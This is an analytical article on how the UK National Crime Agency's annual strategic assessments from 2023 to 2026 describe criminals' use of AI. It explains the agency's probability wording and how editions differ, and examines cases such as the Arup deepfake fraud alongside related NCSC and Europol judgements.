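# How the UK National Crime Agency's annual crime assessments describe criminal use of AI

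## What the National Strategic Assessment is and how to read its wording

The National Strategic Assessment of Serious and Organised Crime is a public report that the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) issues once a year. It sets out how much danger the agency thinks serious and organised crime poses to the country, which kinds are growing, and why. The 2023 to 2026 editions span the years in which generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in data, became an everyday product. Together they form an official record of what British law enforcement believed each year about how criminals were using AI.

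The assessments need to be read with some care because most of their sentences about AI are short and unsourced, and much of the meaning depends on single words such as "likely".

### Who writes it and for whom

The NCA dates from 2013. Its director general, Graeme Biggar, described its work in a launch speech, which the agency published as *Director General Graeme Biggar launches National Strategic Assessment* (2023). The agency's main job is to reduce crime, through its own investigations and by leading the work of other law enforcement bodies. To support this, it gathers and analyses intelligence, and the assessment is a product of that analysis. The Home Office sets national strategy and the NCA leads the operational response, which Biggar said involved some 75 organisations.

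The National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2023 for Serious and Organised Crime* (2023) defines "serious and organised crime" more broadly than the phrase suggests. Its definition, taken from a 2018 government strategy, covers people who plan, coordinate and commit serious offences, "whether individually, in groups and/or as part of transnational networks". It therefore includes someone who works alone to make child abuse images with an AI tool.

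The National Assessments Centre, the NCA's unit for intelligence reporting, compiles the National Strategic Assessment. The acknowledgements in the National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2025 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2025) list the contributors: police forces, prosecutors, Border Force and the tax authority; the intelligence agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre; government departments; Europol and Interpol; regulators; and universities, charities, banks and technology companies. Opal, a national police intelligence unit, wrote the whole section on organised theft. This range of contributors is useful for a subject like AI because banks and technology companies may well see misuse before the police do, but readers can rarely tell who supplied a given sentence. For instance, the 2025 edition includes a prediction about deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered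 video, images or audio that pass for a real person) from "some industry figures" without naming them.

Biggar said in 2023 that more detailed, classified assessments inform the police, the intelligence agencies and government alongside the public one. A statement about AI may therefore rest on unpublished evidence. A missing citation is weak grounds for dismissing the statement, but it still leaves readers with no evidence to check.

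The agency also uses its findings to argue for policy. In the National Crime Agency's *NCA launches the National Strategic Assessment 2026* (2026), Biggar used the finding that technology is reshaping crime to argue for a National Police Service, a new body into which the government has decided to merge the NCA and Counter Terrorism Policing. Using the finding this way doesn't make it wrong, but it gives the agency a stake in how dramatic the finding sounds, so readers have reason to look for the evidence behind the stronger phrases.

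### The probability yardstick

All four editions use the "probability yardstick", a scale that ties certain words to ranges of probability so that analysts working on different crimes mean the same thing by them. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for UK intelligence analysts, defines the scale. Its ranges were the same in 2026 as in 2023.

| Term | Probability |
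|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Some of these terms are easy to misread. A "realistic possibility" is just short of an even chance, which is higher than it sounds. When analysts call something "likely", they can expect to be wrong between a quarter and nearly half of the time. Because there are gaps between the ranges, a change from "likely" to "highly likely" means a rise of at least 5 percentage points (from 75 to 80), and it can be as many as 35 (from 55 to 90).

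The scale measures confidence and nothing else. If an increase is "almost certain", it may still be tiny.

In the overview of the 2025 edition, the National Crime Agency judges that developments in automation technology and AI are "likely to be increasing the speed and volume" of offending, as well as the harm to victims. "Likely" here means that the agency sees a 55 to 75% probability that these technologies are already having this effect. Because the sentence groups AI with automation in general, it could be true even if ordinary scripts and bulk-messaging software accounted for nearly all of the increase.

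The other sentence concerns crime outside child sexual abuse. The agency writes that generative AI "almost certainly has the potential to enhance offender capabilities" and to increase the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. The probability of 95% or more applies to the words "has the potential". The agency gives no figure for the probability that offenders really are mounting more and better attacks with generative AI, which could be 90% or 5% without making the sentence false.

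The agency's text distinguishes AI's potential from its current use. Immediately before the sentence about potential, it states that generative AI "has not yet been integrated into most" serious and organised offending. A reader who ranked the two judgements by their yardstick words would wrongly treat the "almost certainly" judgement as stronger evidence of change than the "likely" one, when only the "likely" judgement claims that offending has changed.

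### Sentences with no yardstick word

Many of the statements about AI include no term from the probability scale. The 2025 edition, for example, says in its fraud chapter that criminals "continue to adopt generative artificial intelligence", and in its technology chapter that the use of generative AI "will continue to increase in 2025". The National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026) says AI tools are "lowering barriers to entry" for people with little technical skill.

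When a statement has no yardstick word, it is safer to assume that the agency hasn't indicated how confident it is. The agency says it uses the yardstick because certainty about a development is not always possible, which suggests that it regards a statement without a yardstick word as settled. That reading works for something investigators have seen, such as a case that went to court, but it can't work for "will continue to increase in 2025", which was a forecast when the agency wrote it.

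The same edition can state a point as fact in one place and as a probability in another. In his foreword to the 2025 edition, Biggar wrote that trends including the wider adoption of AI "are allowing offenders to scale their offending more readily". A few pages later, the analysts describe nearly the same point, about speed and volume, as only "likely". A newspaper that quoted the foreword would present as fact a claim to which the body of the document gives a 55 to 75% probability.

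Readers can more easily judge the agency's use of a yardstick term when it gives figures, as it does in the people-smuggling section of the 2024 edition, which the immigration news service EIN reproduces in *Highly likely that threat from organised immigration crime has increased in 2024* (2024). The agency says it is "highly likely" that the threat had increased going into 2024, and reports that 14,120 people arrived by small boat between 1 January and 11 July 2024, up about 7.5% from 13,133 in the same period of 2023. It rarely gives figures of this kind for its statements about AI.

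### Comparing one edition with another

Biggar launched the 2023 edition on 18 July 2023. The National Crime Agency announced the next one in *There has never been a more dangerous time to take drugs*, dated 15 August 2024. The agency launched the 2025 edition on 25 March 2025, and Biggar's speech for the 2026 edition is dated 17 March 2026.

| Edition | Published | Period covered | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
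| 2023 | 18 July 2023 | January to December 2022 | By crime type, with separate treatment of the border, criminal use of technology, and corruption |
| 2024 | 15 August 2024 | 2023, with some data to July 2024 | By crime type; a baseline that looks back over the decade since 2013 |
| 2025 | 25 March 2025 | September 2023 to October 2024, with some data to December 2024 | By crime type; stresses what changed in 2024 |
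| 2026 | 17 March 2026 | January to December 2025, with some data to March 2026 | By domain: communities, the border, transnational networks, online, finance |

The agency publishes each edition some months after the period it covers ends. The gap was six and a half months for the 2023 edition, seven and a half for 2024, a little under five for 2025, and two and a half for 2026. The oldest intelligence in the 2025 edition was about eighteen months old at publication. This delay matters much more for AI than for slow-moving crimes, because it can determine what an edition contains. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, for example, so the year covered by the 2023 edition includes only one month in which ChatGPT was available.

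The collection periods also overlap in one place and leave a gap in another. The 2024 and 2025 editions both cover the last four months of 2023, while neither the 2025 nor the 2026 collection period includes November and December 2024, except where the agency had late data to add. In the 2026 edition, ratings of how each crime changed "in 2025" refer to the twelve months from October 2024 to September 2025.

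A second difficulty is that a change in format can move or remove a sentence even when the NCA's view has not changed. The 2024 edition was a baseline, meant to describe each kind of crime in full, while the next two concentrate on change. If the agency described a use of AI in 2024 and left it out in 2025, it may have dropped the claim or simply had nothing new to report. The 2026 edition also removed the chapters on individual crimes, including the one on child sexual abuse, which in 2025 had contained a full-page chart of the ways offenders use AI.

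In 2026 the National Crime Agency also began rating threat (offenders' intent, capability and opportunity) separately from harm (the damage they do). The agency had rated the threat from fraud as increasing in 2024. For 2025 it rated the threat "No Change" but the harm "Increase". A reader who compared only the threat ratings would conclude that fraud had levelled off. When "No Change" follows a rise, as it does for child sexual abuse, it means that the threat has stayed at the higher level.

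The National Crime Agency has warned against this kind of misreading in a case unrelated to AI. In 2023 it counted at least 59,000 people involved in serious and organised crime in the UK, excluding child sexual abuse, down from an earlier figure of at least 70,000. The agency attributed the fall to changes in how it and others recorded data, which had set a clearer and higher threshold for inclusion, and said it did not indicate less crime.

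A difference in wording is good evidence that the agency's judgement has changed if the agency says so outright. It is also good evidence if both sentences concern the same crime and technology, both describe the present or both describe the future, and either the claim or its term from the probability yardstick has changed. Otherwise, a change in the report's format is the first explanation to consider.

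### What crime records can and cannot confirm

A count of crimes committed with AI would help check the agency's statements, but the main crime figures in the recent editions do not separate AI-enabled offences from others. It is unclear whether UK police forces mark an offence as AI-enabled when they record it. The 2026 edition, for example, gives 104,266 child sexual abuse offences reported to police in England and Wales in the year to September 2025, 3% more than the 101,184 of the year before. These totals do not show how many of the 3,082 additional offences, if any, involved AI.

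If forces do not mark AI use when they record offences, the assessment's statements about AI have to rest on intelligence, individual cases and reports from outside bodies, not on a national count. Recorded crime could then neither confirm nor refute the judgement that AI is "likely" raising the volume of offending. The agency's more reassuring statement that most offenders have not yet taken up generative AI would also be a judgement made without a count.

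A marker on police records would be of limited help, because many offences never reach the police and victims often can't tell what tools an offender used. The National Crime Agency estimates in its 2025 edition that people report only 14% of frauds against individuals to the police or to Action Fraud, the national reporting service. In the year to March 2023, only 9% of adult fraud victims could say anything about the offender. Victims are unlikely to know whether a person or a language model wrote the email that fooled them. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks people directly about their experience of crime, picks up far more fraud (an estimated 3.9 million incidents in the year to September 2024), but it also depends on victims knowing what happened to them.

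The agency points out that one recorded child sexual abuse offence can cover many separate images. Where online grooming leads to physical abuse, police record the most serious physical offence instead of the grooming. If an offender used an AI-generated persona to win a child's trust and then abused the child in person, the figures would include the physical offence but not show the use of AI. An investigator who has an abuse image can at least examine it for signs that it was AI-generated. A phishing email offers much less evidence of how it was written, which is probably one reason why the evidence on AI is firmer for abuse imagery than for fraud or cybercrime.

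## The 2023 and 2024 editions and the first warnings about generative AI

The NCA's 2023 edition, published in July of that year, does not mention artificial intelligence, although ChatGPT had been available for more than seven months. In his launch speech the same day, Graeme Biggar warned that the agency was already seeing AI-made images of child abuse and that fraudsters were also using AI. The August 2024 edition is the first of the four to include a passage on AI.

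### Technology in the 2023 edition

The 2023 edition covers technology at length, but the closest it comes to AI is a sentence about "automation and smart technology" in the technology chapter, and that sentence concerns criminals tampering with automated systems, not using them. In the foreword, Biggar wrote, "Online is the new frontline", and criticised technology companies for rolling out end-to-end encryption, which stops anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message. The overview lists "the exploitation of technology" among the year's four main trends and gives as examples ransomware (software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment), social media, encryption, cryptocurrency and tracking devices.

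The agency did single out one emerging technology, extended reality, which covers virtual reality, augmented reality and mixtures of the two. It cited a forecast that the world would spend $59 billion on virtual and augmented reality in 2022, and gave the subject a full-page diagram in the child sexual abuse chapter. It saw a "realistic possibility" that extreme or indecent acts in a virtual world could be an early step towards further offending against children.

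Deepfakes appear only in that diagram, where the agency defined them as manipulation of "existing real world imagery", commonly by swapping faces or altering voices. This definition excludes images that a model generates from a typed description. At the launch, Biggar warned about wholly generated images of this kind.

The agency's main concern about abuse imagery, however, was sexual images that children take of themselves, sometimes because an offender has manipulated or coerced them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse imagery online and works to remove it, had classed 72% of the reports it assessed as containing such images. The agency judged the overall threat of child sexual abuse to be high but unchanged from 2021.

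Readers would most expect AI to come up in the chapters on fraud and cybercrime, since both crimes depend heavily on persuasive messages. In the fraud chapter, the agency wrote about social engineering (deceiving people into giving up money, data or access), stolen data and money laundering. Its case study was a call centre in rented accommodation in Bucharest, where callers worked from a script and posed as a financial regulator to people who had already lost money to investment fraud. Police identified over 700 potential UK victims. Elsewhere in the edition, the agency described iSpoof, a website that let fraudsters appear to be calling from a bank or tax office. At one stage its users were contacting almost 20 people a minute, and confirmed UK losses came to £43 million. These groups used a script and fake caller IDs to carry out impersonation on a scale that people now associate with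 AI.

In the cybercrime chapter, the agency wrote that online marketplaces sold hacking tools and access to other people's systems, which allowed "cyber criminals with only basic capabilities" to do serious harm. Officials would soon make the same argument about AI. Because unskilled offenders could already buy these tools and access, a later rise in their attacks would not by itself be evidence that AI had caused it.

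None of the remaining chapters mentions AI either, though the agency did cover new technology when police had physical examples of it. In the firearms chapter, it reported that officers were recovering more home-made guns with 3D-printed parts, and judged it "highly likely" that criminals were becoming more interested in them.

### Biggar's warnings at the launch

In the speech, which the National Crime Agency published, Biggar said the agency had "begun to see hyper realistic images and videos entirely created through Artificial Intelligence". He expected them to make it harder to identify real children who need protecting. Investigators who find abuse images try to identify the child. If synthetic images circulate alongside photographs, officers may search for a child who doesn't exist or dismiss a photograph of a real child as synthetic.

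He also said that AI images, which would add to the abuse material already available, would further normalise abuse. Earlier in the speech he had blamed the internet for part of a real increase in the number of people who pose a sexual risk to children, because images were widely available and groups of offenders shared and discussed them.

Finally, he said the agency assesses that viewing such images, "whether real or AI generated", materially increases the risk that offenders will go on to abuse children themselves. The foreword to the assessment has nearly the same statement about "indecent images of children", but without the reference to AI.

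These claims need different kinds of evidence. Investigators can establish that AI-made images exist by finding some. To learn whether viewing them leads to physical abuse, researchers need to know what viewers did afterwards, and in July 2023 realistic AI images were too new for much of that evidence to exist. Biggar was probably applying to AI images a conclusion the agency had reached about photographs. This is reasonable, especially if viewers can't tell the two apart, but he gave no separate evidence that AI images have the same effect.

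He said that criminals were using generative AI to make fraud more believable, by making better deepfake videos and using ChatGPT to write "more compelling phishing emails" (messages that trick people into handing over money or passwords). He gave no cases or figures. In his passage on ransomware, he didn't mention AI and said that basic cyber security would defeat most attacks.

Biggar attached no probabilities to his remarks on AI, and on other subjects he spoke more loosely than his analysts wrote. In the assessment, the agency called it a "realistic possibility" that three quarters of fraud against the UK came wholly or partly from overseas. In the speech, he introduced the 75% figure with "We assess that" and did not mention that the analysts had put the chance at even or slightly less. He also described the rise in small-boat arrivals as "a near doubling", when the figure in the assessment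 is 60%. His AI remarks are therefore good evidence of what worried the agency in mid-2023, but much weaker evidence of how sure it was.

### Why the speech and the document differ

Some press coverage confused the 2023 assessment with Biggar's speech. *AI could increase incidents of child sexual abuse*, in the children's services magazine CYP Now, reported the agency's concern about "hyper realistic images and videos" and cited a remark about more crime taking place online or being "enabled by technology". It attributed both phrases to the assessment, but they are from the speech. Professional Security, a trade magazine, quoted Biggar's remark about generative AI and fraud and correctly attributed it to his speech.

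The mistake was easy to make, because the agency released the assessment and Biggar's speech on the same day, and Biggar introduced the speech as a selection of "key points from that assessment". But a reader comparing editions who relied on the magazine's account would think that the agency had already put AI into its written assessment in 2023, and would miss that the passage in the 2024 edition was new.

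The gap is probably mainly because the document covers 2022, almost all of it before ChatGPT was released, while Biggar was describing what the agency was seeing in mid-2023.

Timing doesn't fully explain the omission. The agency added some later events, including a murder sentence from April 2023, and made predictions about extended reality. It could also have mentioned AI briefly, and it gave no reason for leaving it out. Biggar's remarks on the day of publication show that the agency saw a threat from AI despite the omission.

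### The AI passage in the 2024 edition

The National Crime Agency (2024) added a paragraph on criminals' use of AI to the technology chapter of the next edition. Much of the surrounding text repeats the 2023 chapter almost word for word, so a change of format can't explain the addition. The table lists the agency's three statements about AI alongside the chapter's prediction about extended reality.

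| Subject | The agency's statement in 2024 | Yardstick term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended reality, future | Criminals will use virtual spaces for serious and organised crime, such as fraud | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| AI, future | Criminals will seek to exploit AI as it advances | Likely | 55–75% |
| AI, present | Criminals already use large language models and image generators in child sexual abuse, cybercrime and fraud | None | Not given |
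| AI, present | The spread of AI is enabling "some criminals" to offend at a scale and sophistication previously beyond them | Almost certainly | 95–100% |

Taken literally, the agency's wording implies more confidence that criminals would use virtual reality than that they would try to exploit better AI, even though the agency also reported that criminals were already using AI. The agency probably didn't mean this, because offenders who already use language models (AI models that work with text) are almost certain to try better ones. It had carried over the extended reality passage from 2023 and reworked the prediction in it, perhaps without checking it against the new paragraph on AI.

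The statement about current use is the most informative of the three because it names the crimes and describes something that is happening, but the agency didn't say which tools offenders used for which crime. In a speech the year before, Biggar had linked AI-generated images to child sexual abuse, and deepfake video and ChatGPT to fraud. The chapter gives no example of how offenders used AI in cybercrime.

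The phrase "almost certainly" means the agency was at least 95% sure that AI was already making some offenders more capable. "Some criminals" could mean a few dozen people or many thousands, and the agency did not claim that AI had raised the total amount of crime. It also saw potential for police and companies to use AI themselves, for example to pick out suspicious transactions that may point to investment fraud.

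An unofficial copy of the agency's web pages includes the foreword and technology chapter. The 2024 chapters on individual crimes and the five-year outlook may contain more about AI, but they are hard to find.

### Life online as the main cause

Biggar did not name AI in his foreword to the National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment of Serious and Organised Crime 2024* (2024). He wrote that serious and organised crime had grown since 2013 while crime overall had fallen. He put this down partly to cheaper and more potent drugs, but mainly to the "societal shift to living more of our lives online". The agency summarised the edition similarly in its annual report for 2023 to 2024, citing "our increasingly online lives" and unspecified "new technology".

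Police recorded 20,000 child sexual abuse crimes in 2013 and nearly 107,000 in 2022, according to Police Science's *The fight against child sexual abuse*. Generative AI became widely available towards the end of that period, so it can explain only a small part of the rise. Fraud had also moved online. Plenitude Consulting's *NCA publishes National Strategic Assessment of Serious and Organised Crime 2024* (2024) cites the edition's figure that 89% of the frauds reported to Action Fraud were cyber-enabled, compared with 37% in 2012–13.

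The changes during 2023 are a slightly better test of AI's effect, because ChatGPT was available all year. The agency said offenders were using AI in three crimes: child sexual abuse, cybercrime and fraud. Biggar reported "marked increases" in the threat and harm from the first two, but said the threat from fraud had fallen. He wrote that high-harm fraud had not fallen but the total volume of fraud had, largely because of industry counter-measures.

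A crime can decline even as criminals adopt a new tool for committing it. AI may still have helped fraudsters, since fraud might have fallen further without it. The two increases are also hard to interpret, because both crimes were already growing before generative AI arrived.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's January 2024 judgement

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published its own judgement on AI and cybercrime seven months before the 2024 edition came out. Its main conclusion, as reported in *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI, NCSC warns* (Jacques, 2024), was that AI was already being used in malicious cyber activity and would "almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks", including ransomware, over the next two years. The centre also thought that AI lowered the barrier to entry for novice criminals,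 hackers for hire and politically motivated hackers.

However, the quantity and quality of training data would limit how effective generative AI models could be, according to a press release that Finextra published as *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI, NCSC warns*. The NCSC compared the growing trade in AI-enabled capability to "ransomware as a service", in which groups supply ransomware to other criminals who carry out the attacks. The NCSC and the NCA had described this arrangement in a joint report in September 2023.

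The NCA publicly backed the January judgement. In NCSC's *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, James Babbage, the agency's director general for threats, said the report showed that the ransomware threat was "likely" to grow. On the yardstick, "likely" means a much lower probability than "almost certainly", although a press release quotation may not have been worded with the yardstick in mind. The agency also considered it "unlikely" that another kind of cybercrime would replace ransomware in 2024, because ransomware was profitable and had an established business model. Evidently it did not expect AI to produce a new leading form of cybercrime that year.

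By August the agency took much the same position as the centre, including the words "almost certainly" and the idea that AI lets offenders do what they previously couldn't. It applied this idea to fraud and child sexual abuse as well as cybercrime. But it was more cautious than the centre, which had predicted that attacks in general would become more frequent and more damaging. The agency said only that AI was helping some criminals. It did not cite the centre in this passage, so it is unclear whether it reached its view independently. If it relied on the centre's analysis, the two statements amount to one piece of evidence.

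Later in 2024 the NCSC began to describe its prediction as already happening. Its *Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn* stated that cybercriminals use AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. Its next sentence refers to the January assessment, but that assessment's forecast of more attacks is not evidence that attacks had increased.

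## The 2025 edition and its judgement that AI was not yet widely adopted

In the 2024 edition, the National Crime Agency wrote that AI was making "some criminals" more capable, but did not say how many. In the overview of the 2025 edition, published in March 2025, it wrote that offenders had not yet built generative AI into most serious and organised crime. The technology chapter added that there had "not yet been a widespread adoption" of it by serious and organised criminals. The exception was child sexual abuse, where offenders were already using AI to produce more material.

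These statements differ slightly in meaning. If 40% of offenders used generative AI, most would still be managing without it, but few people would deny that it was widely adopted. The agency therefore probably meant that well under half of offenders used it, though it gave no figure or yardstick term for either statement.

The 2025 edition also judged that, for now, generative AI "serves to amplify existing risks, rather than creating new ones", meaning that criminals were using it to commit familiar crimes more often or more convincingly.

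The agency thought it "highly likely" (80 to 90%) that more organised crime groups and lone offenders would use AI as it became cheaper and more accessible. This is a modest forecast, since a few dozen new users would fulfil it. The emphasis on price is also questionable. The agency noted that 41% of UK internet users aged over 16 had used a generative AI tool in the past year. The best-known chatbots had free versions, so price can hardly have kept criminals from using them, though it may have mattered more for convincing fake video.

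A likelier reason is that criminals already had tools that worked, so they had little incentive to learn new ones until the old ones stopped working. For example, in March 2024 the agency shut down Russian Coms, a service that let fraudsters appear to be calling from a bank. Its users had made over 1.3 million calls to 500,000 UK phone numbers since 2021, and the agency's account of the case does not mention AI.

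The agency used weaker wording about AI in 2025 than in 2024, probably because it treated child sexual abuse separately. In 2024 it was almost certain that AI was helping some criminals, a judgement that included child sexual abuse. In 2025 it was almost certain only that generative AI had the potential to help criminals outside child sexual abuse. But it still described criminals using AI in the 2025 fraud chapter, so the weaker wording is poor evidence that its judgement had changed.

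### Child sexual abuse as the exception

The agency wrote that offenders were increasingly using generative AI to make "partial and fully synthetic" abuse material, some of it sadistic or extreme. It expected this to increase the total volume online and the pressure on law enforcement. It also warned that AI systems without safeguards would make it harder to identify and protect victims, which had been Biggar's concern in 2023.

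A table in the chapter lists five uses of AI. Offenders can use it to groom children by deceiving them about who they are talking to, to conceal their own identity, to extort victims with fake sexual images, and to produce abuse material at scale. The agency calls the fifth use "pathways to offending". This covers sexualised conversations with simulated child characters, which the agency says promote high-risk sexual behaviour.

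The table lists what offenders can do with AI, but not how often they do it. The agency reports a clear increase only in the production of material. It judged that access to technology such as chatbots, together with guides that offenders share online, had "likely" worsened the financially motivated sexual extortion of children. It also reported that police-recorded extortion fell in the first half of 2024, but said the fall was too recent to count as a trend. The overview applies this fall to financially motivated extortion and the chapter applies it to sexually motivated extortion, so one of the two is probably a slip. The agency gives no AI case or figure for grooming, concealment or pathways into offending.

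The published evidence is limited even for the production of material. The agency referred to "recent substantial convictions" without naming them. It said the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US organisation that receives reports of abuse material, was "expected to have seen" a significant rise in reports involving generative AI during 2024. The chapter's only case study, about an administrator of an abuse site, does not mention AI.

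Firmer evidence comes from elsewhere in Europe. Europol's *EU SOCTA 2025* (2025), a threat assessment by the EU's law enforcement agency, describes a February 2025 operation in which police arrested 25 people around the world. The main suspect, a Danish national, ran an online platform where he distributed wholly AI-generated abuse material he had made himself. Its community had about 1,500 subscribing members. This shows that synthetic material had an organised audience as well as individual makers by early 2025, which supports the NCA's decision to treat this crime as an exception.

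### Fraud and the Arup video meeting

In the fraud chapter, the agency wrote that criminals had used deepfake video and cloned voices in "CEO fraud", where someone impersonates a senior manager to make an employee send money. Its one example was a virtual meeting in February 2024, where criminals used deepfakes of colleagues to trick a finance worker into transferring £20 million. The agency did not name the company.

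The company was Arup, the British design and engineering firm behind the Sydney Opera House. *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024), published in the business magazine Fortune, reported that an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office had sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transactions. Arup confirmed to the magazine that "fake voices and images were used" and said that the fraudsters had not compromised its internal systems. The loss was 200 million Hong Kong dollars. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* converts this to £20 million, the same figure the NCA gives.

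The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, explains how the fraud worked, again without naming Arup. Someone posing as the chief financial officer at the UK head office sent the employee a phishing email with an invitation to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Police believed the fraudsters had made the video beforehand from public footage and recordings of the chief financial officer, so the employee never interacted with anyone at the meeting. The fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. According to Prakash, the employee was suspicious at first and discovered the fraud after checking with head office.

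The case fits the judgement that AI amplifies existing risks. Fraudsters were already using fake emails and payment instructions in CEO fraud. In this case, they used AI only to fake the meeting, although that may have been what overcame the employee's doubts.

The Arup case is weaker evidence about fraud in the UK. The NCA did not mention that the employee worked in Hong Kong, and it dated the fraud to February, although Hong Kong police had received the report at the end of January. The case was also highly unusual. Hong Kong police began keeping separate statistics on deepfake fraud in 2023 and had received three cases by the end of May 2024, with this one accounting for about 98% of the money involved. The NCA cites an FBI assessment that business email compromise, which includes CEO fraud, had cost at least $5 billion a year worldwide over the past decade. Arup's loss is about 0.5% of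 that annual figure.

The Crime Survey's estimate of overall fraud in England and Wales rose by 19%, but the National Crime Agency noted that the total was similar to the level in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. To explain the increase in one type of card fraud, the agency pointed to criminals loading stolen card details into digital wallets, not to AI.

### Cybercrime without an example

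The agency predicted in its technology chapter that the use of generative AI would grow during 2025, especially in cybercrime and two other types of crime. Yet its cyber chapter did not mention AI. That chapter covered ransomware, attacks that flood websites with traffic, and young English-speaking hackers who trick people by email and phone. Its case study was a website, run by a 17-year-old administrator, that sold attacks to people with little technical skill.

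Readers therefore have no example to judge the prediction against. The agency may have left AI out because it had seen nothing new, or because investigators can rarely tell whether an attacker used AI.

In January 2024, the National Cyber Security Centre forecast more and worse cyber attacks over the next two years. The chapter's figures show no sign yet of an AI-driven rise in reported ransomware incidents. The NCA received 547 UK reports in the year to October 2024, slightly fewer than the 560 of the year before. These figures don't refute the forecast, which had more than a year left to run and covered more than ransomware. The NCA also thought that police action against LockBit and BlackCat, two leading kinds of ransomware, had helped to prevent an increase.

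### Whether people will be able to detect deepfakes in 2029

The agency's boldest claim about AI was that human detection of deepfakes was "almost certain" to "become impossible by 2029". In support, it cited only unnamed "industry figures", who expected even the best experts to fail by 2025.

This does little to justify the date. Either the industry figures were right and the agency's forecast was four years too late, or they were wrong and the agency was relying on people who had misjudged the technology. Companies that sell deepfake detection software have an interest in predictions like this one, but readers cannot tell whether the industry figures had such an interest because they are not named.

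It is also unclear what would count as impossible. Criminals will presumably still make some crude deepfakes in 2029, so the agency must have meant the best ones. Researchers could test this by showing people equal numbers of genuine and fake clips. Viewers who got only about 50% right would be doing no better than guessing. That result would not prove the agency's point if trained specialists scored much higher, and a result for photographs might not hold for live video or a voice on the phone. The agency cited no tests, so its probability of at least 95% is weakly supported.

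In its 2024 reply, the Hong Kong government passed on police advice for catching deepfakes, which was to ask the caller to turn their head, test them through the conversation, and phone to verify any request for money. Better software will probably defeat the visual checks, but calling a number the employee already trusts would still work.

The forecast matters more for child sexual abuse. Investigators cannot question an image the way someone can question a suspicious caller, so if they could no longer tell by eye whether it shows a real child, they would depend on software or on other evidence of where the file came from. The agency's forecast covers only detection by people, not how well software will do.

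### Whether criminals adopt technology faster than the police

The agency also wrote that criminals generally take up new technologies faster than government and law enforcement do. It attributed this to ethical, legislative and procurement factors and a limited capacity to train staff, and said these constraints typically do not affect offenders.

This is plausible, since a fraudster can start using a chatbot right away, while a police force has to buy it lawfully and train people to use it. But slow adoption by the police does not show that criminals adopt AI quickly, and in the same chapter the agency said that criminals had not widely adopted generative AI. Given how many internet users had tried it, criminals may even have been behind the general public, although trying a chatbot once is much easier than building it into a criminal business.

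The agency's findings on firearms also suggest that criminals do not always adopt a new technology that interests them. In 2023 it pointed to growing criminal interest in 3D-printed guns. In 2025 it reported that criminals did not seek them out, often because they saw them as poor quality or low status, and that almost certainly none of the criminal shootings in 2024 had involved one. But it also said that makers of phishing tools had switched to encrypted messaging to get round filters, which suggests that offenders can move quickly when a new method solves a problem for them.

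Elsewhere in the chapter, the agency said more cautiously that once a technology has benefited one organised crime group, others are "likely" to adopt it if it is accessible and affordable. This fits the evidence better because it allows for technologies that criminals ignore. To test the claim about speed, researchers would need to compare when criminals and police each began using the same technology, but the agency gave no such dates.

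### Two outside judgements from March 2025

Two other assessments of criminal AI use came out within days of the NCA's. One was *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025), from Lancaster University and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It said that criminals' use of AI "remains at an early stage" but that there was widespread evidence of "a substantial acceleration", particularly in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams.

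This matches the NCA's judgement of how widely criminals were using AI, and adds one about how fast their use was growing. Use can grow quickly and still be uncommon. For example, if the share of offenders using AI rose from 1% to 4%, it would have quadrupled, but 96% would still not be using it.

Researchers spent four months consulting and interviewing people in government, industry and law enforcement in the UK and Europe, according to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*. Interviews can show what investigators are seeing, but not how common it is. The NCA consults the same kinds of organisation for its assessment, so the researchers and the NCA may agree partly because they asked the same people. The researchers concluded that UK law enforcement lacked the tools to tackle AI-enabled crime. This supports the NCA's view that the police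 are slow to adopt technology, but it is little evidence of how quickly criminals are adopting it.

The other was Europol's, published on 18 March 2025, a week before the NCA's. Europol used much stronger language, writing that generative AI had "drastically reduced the barriers to entry for digital crimes". The NCA did not make that claim about AI that year. Europol also wrote that cloned voices and live deepfakes were enabling "new forms of fraud, extortion, and identity theft", which seems to contradict the NCA's view that AI was not yet creating new risks.

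The disagreement is mostly about labels. Europol's fraud chapter discusses deepfakes of chief executives under business email compromise, an established crime, and the NCA also treats them as a new way to commit an old fraud. Europol mainly described what AI makes possible for criminals and did not say that most were using it, while the NCA judged how many had adopted it.

Europol and the NCA do differ on child sexual abuse material. Europol wrote that accessible AI tools had already "multiplied the volume" online, whereas the NCA said only that AI would increase it. Taken literally, "multiplied" means that the volume had at least doubled, but Europol gave no figure. The NCA's edition reports a 6% rise in 2024 in the number of webpages that the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed as containing such images. This doesn't show how much the volume of images grew, because one page can hold many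 images.

According to its foreword, Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) draws on intelligence from thousands of investigations each year, as well as on outside experts and companies. This is a much larger base than a set of interviews, but Europol did not report how many of those investigations involved AI. The assessment does not mention AI when describing its main ransomware case, LockBit, or its main investment fraud case, a cannabis scheme with reported losses of about €645 million. Europol also contributes to the NCA's assessment, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

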